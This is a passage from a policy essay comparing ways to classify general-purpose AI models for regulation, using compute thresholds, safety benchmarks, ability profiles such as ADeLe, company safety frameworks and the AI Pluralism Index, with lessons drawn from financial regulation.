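Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks to tests of general capability. In the first screening, any one of high capability, a warning sign of manipulation or loss of control, or a sensitive use would send a model on to detailed safety tests. How the results would then determine its legal class is less clear. Vanschoren calls the proposal a "dual-trigger" framework but says only that classification would depend on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies. If a model needed both, a mediocre model that readily helped with cyberattacks would escape, which is the kind of case Vanschoren says capability scores miss. If either were enough, the regulator would need to set the safety threshold carefully. Many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a test of how models respond to dangerous requests in 12 categories, so a strict threshold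 might catch most of the market.

Having more tests to choose from does not solve this. One survey cited in the study found 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover very specific problems, and some use questions written by models. The study calls the cost of thorough testing a significant barrier and suggests that developers share testing facilities. It also proposes that experts update the tests about every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for capability benchmarks.

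### An ability profile that ends in one score

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start with a profile of abilities in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre. They use it to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which is the condition that ESM3 fails. They begin with 14 kinds of ability known from psychology and AI research and keep the four they consider most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

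The ADeLe method uses more than 16,000 test questions. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability every question requires. A word puzzle, for example, might require a lot of searching and little arithmetic. The model under test then answers the questions, and its score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation leaves out questions that require more of another ability than of the one being scored, so that a model does not lose marks for logic because a question was hard to read.

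Ideally, the study's levels would also be tied to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3. Checking level 5 this way would take around 100,000 people, so researchers would have to estimate the upper levels from easier questions or from experts.

The resulting profile shows what a model is good and bad at. To reach a legal decision, however, the study combines the scores into a single measure of generality. Of the three averages it compares, the arithmetic mean is the one in which strong areas most easily offset weak ones, and the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) is the one that a weak area lowers most. The last row of the table shows an invented model that scores 5 in three areas and 1 in the fourth.

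| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| Invented uneven model | 4.00 | 3.34 | 2.50 |

The choice of average hardly matters for the real models because their abilities are fairly even, so Burden and colleagues consider the arithmetic mean reasonable for now. It would be the worst choice for the uneven model, which could pass at 4.0 despite a serious gap.

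The choice of cutoff matters much more. The study does not recommend one, but it says 4.0 seems to match what people would intuitively call general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example. In the study's table, GPT-4o scores just below 4.0. So does Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes. A capability test with that cutoff would exclude Llama 3.1 405B from the rules for general-purpose models altogether.

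The study also considers counting rules, such as requiring a model to reach the line in three of the four areas. This allows one weak area, but a small change in a single area can alter the result for models near the line. The result also depends on how the areas are divided. Comprehension and reasoning each have two parts, and the study also counts all six abilities separately. A rule requiring four of the six gives comprehension and reasoning each twice the weight of attention or learning.

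### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies' safety frameworks come closer to keeping indicators apart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set separate thresholds for different dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model that crosses one gets safeguards against that danger. Vanschoren notes that some of Anthropic's measures focus on stopping models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tying safeguards to specific dangers avoids the mismatch in the case of C, where a user count would trigger duties meant to address weapons and hacking.

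Even these frameworks can produce a single grade. The first version of OpenAI's, from 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and the overall rating was the highest of the four. GPT-4o was medium for persuasion and low for the rest, so its overall rating was medium. Taking the highest rating works like an any-of rule, because low ratings in three areas cannot offset a higher one in the fourth. The overall rating doesn't show which area determined it, but the published details do.

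Companies choose these thresholds themselves and can revise them, and Vanschoren points out that the thresholds follow no common standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says they could still lead the industry to agree on which risks to track, provided outside auditors check the results.

That report also compares four types of threshold for deciding whom a law covers. The criteria are when each figure becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

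| Type of threshold | Example | When a developer knows the figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can build powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Weak guide to risk |
| Model | Results on tests of cyberattack skills | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know |

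Because these figures become available at different times, they can support different legal requirements. A count of users can trigger monitoring or changes to a released model, but it comes too late to require care in choosing the training data. A combined rule could therefore work in stages. Compute would trigger an early notice, test results would determine the safeguards needed before release, and user numbers would trigger checks for bias afterwards. Each stage would use the best figure available at that point, without needing a common score.

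The report advises lawmakers to choose the threshold that fits their purpose, avoid using compute alone, and be wary of standard measures of company size. California's law, passed a few months later, does use revenue, but to spare small firms, a purpose the report accepts.

### Turning pluralism into a score

The appeal of a single number has influenced even an attempt to measure pluralism. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI companies and their systems on how far the people affected can shape a system's goals, data, safeguards and use. The index scores four parts from 0 to 1, namely participation, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. The overall score is their unweighted average.

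Under this formula, a company that gave the public no say could score 0 for participation, 1 for everything else and 0.75 overall, which would be an odd result for an index of people's influence. Mushkani reduces the problem by advising public bodies to set a minimum score for each part when they buy AI systems, which adds an all-of rule to the average. A buyer who required at least 0.5 in every part would reject this company.

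The index handles missing information better than most rankings do. It counts only practices that leave public evidence, and it calculates the score three times: with unknown items scored as zero, with them left out, and with them given full marks. If six of the ten items in one part are known and score 0.5 each, the three results are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Publishing the whole range shows how much a company's position depends on information outsiders don't have. A regulator could report AI test results the same way when a developer has left some out.

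An average can be worth publishing despite its faults. If nobody publishes one, buyers and journalists will probably calculate their own, perhaps with worse weights. Companies may also respond more to a visible ranking than to dozens of separate findings. A fair compromise is to publish the component scores first and the average less prominently, with the minimums beside it.

### What separate indicators cost

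Each added indicator costs money to measure and gives people another definition to dispute. A compute threshold needs one figure from each developer, while the proposals above would add regular safety tests and monthly user counts from hundreds of companies. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to treat unusual cases more fairly could end up protecting the biggest firms from competition.

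Discretion adds delay and legal risk, as American financial regulators discovered. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The law listed ten factors and allowed the council to consider others. The council first selected companies that had $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, on measures such as debt and derivatives. It then studied those companies in detail.

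The council designated four companies. The last, the insurer MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation because the council had departed from its own guidance without explaining why and had not considered the cost to the company. By the end of 2018, the council had withdrawn the other three designations. Some of those companies had changed their business to reduce the risk, which may count as a success. But the MetLife case shows that a regulator that considers many factors can still lose in court if it cannot explain how it used them. A company with good lawyers can challenge each step of such a judgement much more easily than it can dispute a count of its assets.

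The Commission could expect similar legal challenges if it designated a model like ESM3. Until courts ruled, developers of biological models would not know whether the duties applied to them. Letting companies decide for themselves whether they are covered is not a safe alternative. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York rule on AI that did this, and very few companies complied.

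### Evidence on whether several indicators decide better

The best evidence comes from other fields, and it favours fixed rules over free judgement. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting things such as illness or job performance. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. This suggests that a regulator with several good indicators should often combine them by a stated rule and use discretion only in cases the rule was not built for, such as D.

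Researchers could check those formulas' predictions against what happened to thousands of patients or employees. Regulators have no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to learn the right weights or thresholds.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England reported in 2012 that, for about 100 large banks, a simple ratio of capital to total assets had predicted failure in the financial crisis better than the official ratio, which adjusted for the risk of each asset. The official ratio was a single number built from many parts, so this finding counts against complex indices more than against keeping a few simple measures separate.

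There is some evidence that a profile helps to predict what a model can do. According to Burden and colleagues, ADeLe's predictions of success on new questions routinely reach an AUROC of at least 0.85. This means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, both picked at random, ADeLe rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are useful for choosing which tests to run, but they measure a model's ability to answer questions, which is different from its ability or tendency to cause harm.

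None of the studies for the Joint Research Centre on reach, safety tests and ability profiles checks whether its rule would identify harmful models better than compute alone. The ability study compares its rules with each other and with intuitions about which models are general-purpose. The reach study suggests collecting user numbers for several months before setting a threshold, which would at least show whom a rule would cover. A more informative trial would apply several rules to the same models, then have examiners who do not know how the rules classified them assess a sample from above and below each threshold. This would show how many dangerous models each rule missed and how much unnecessary work it created.
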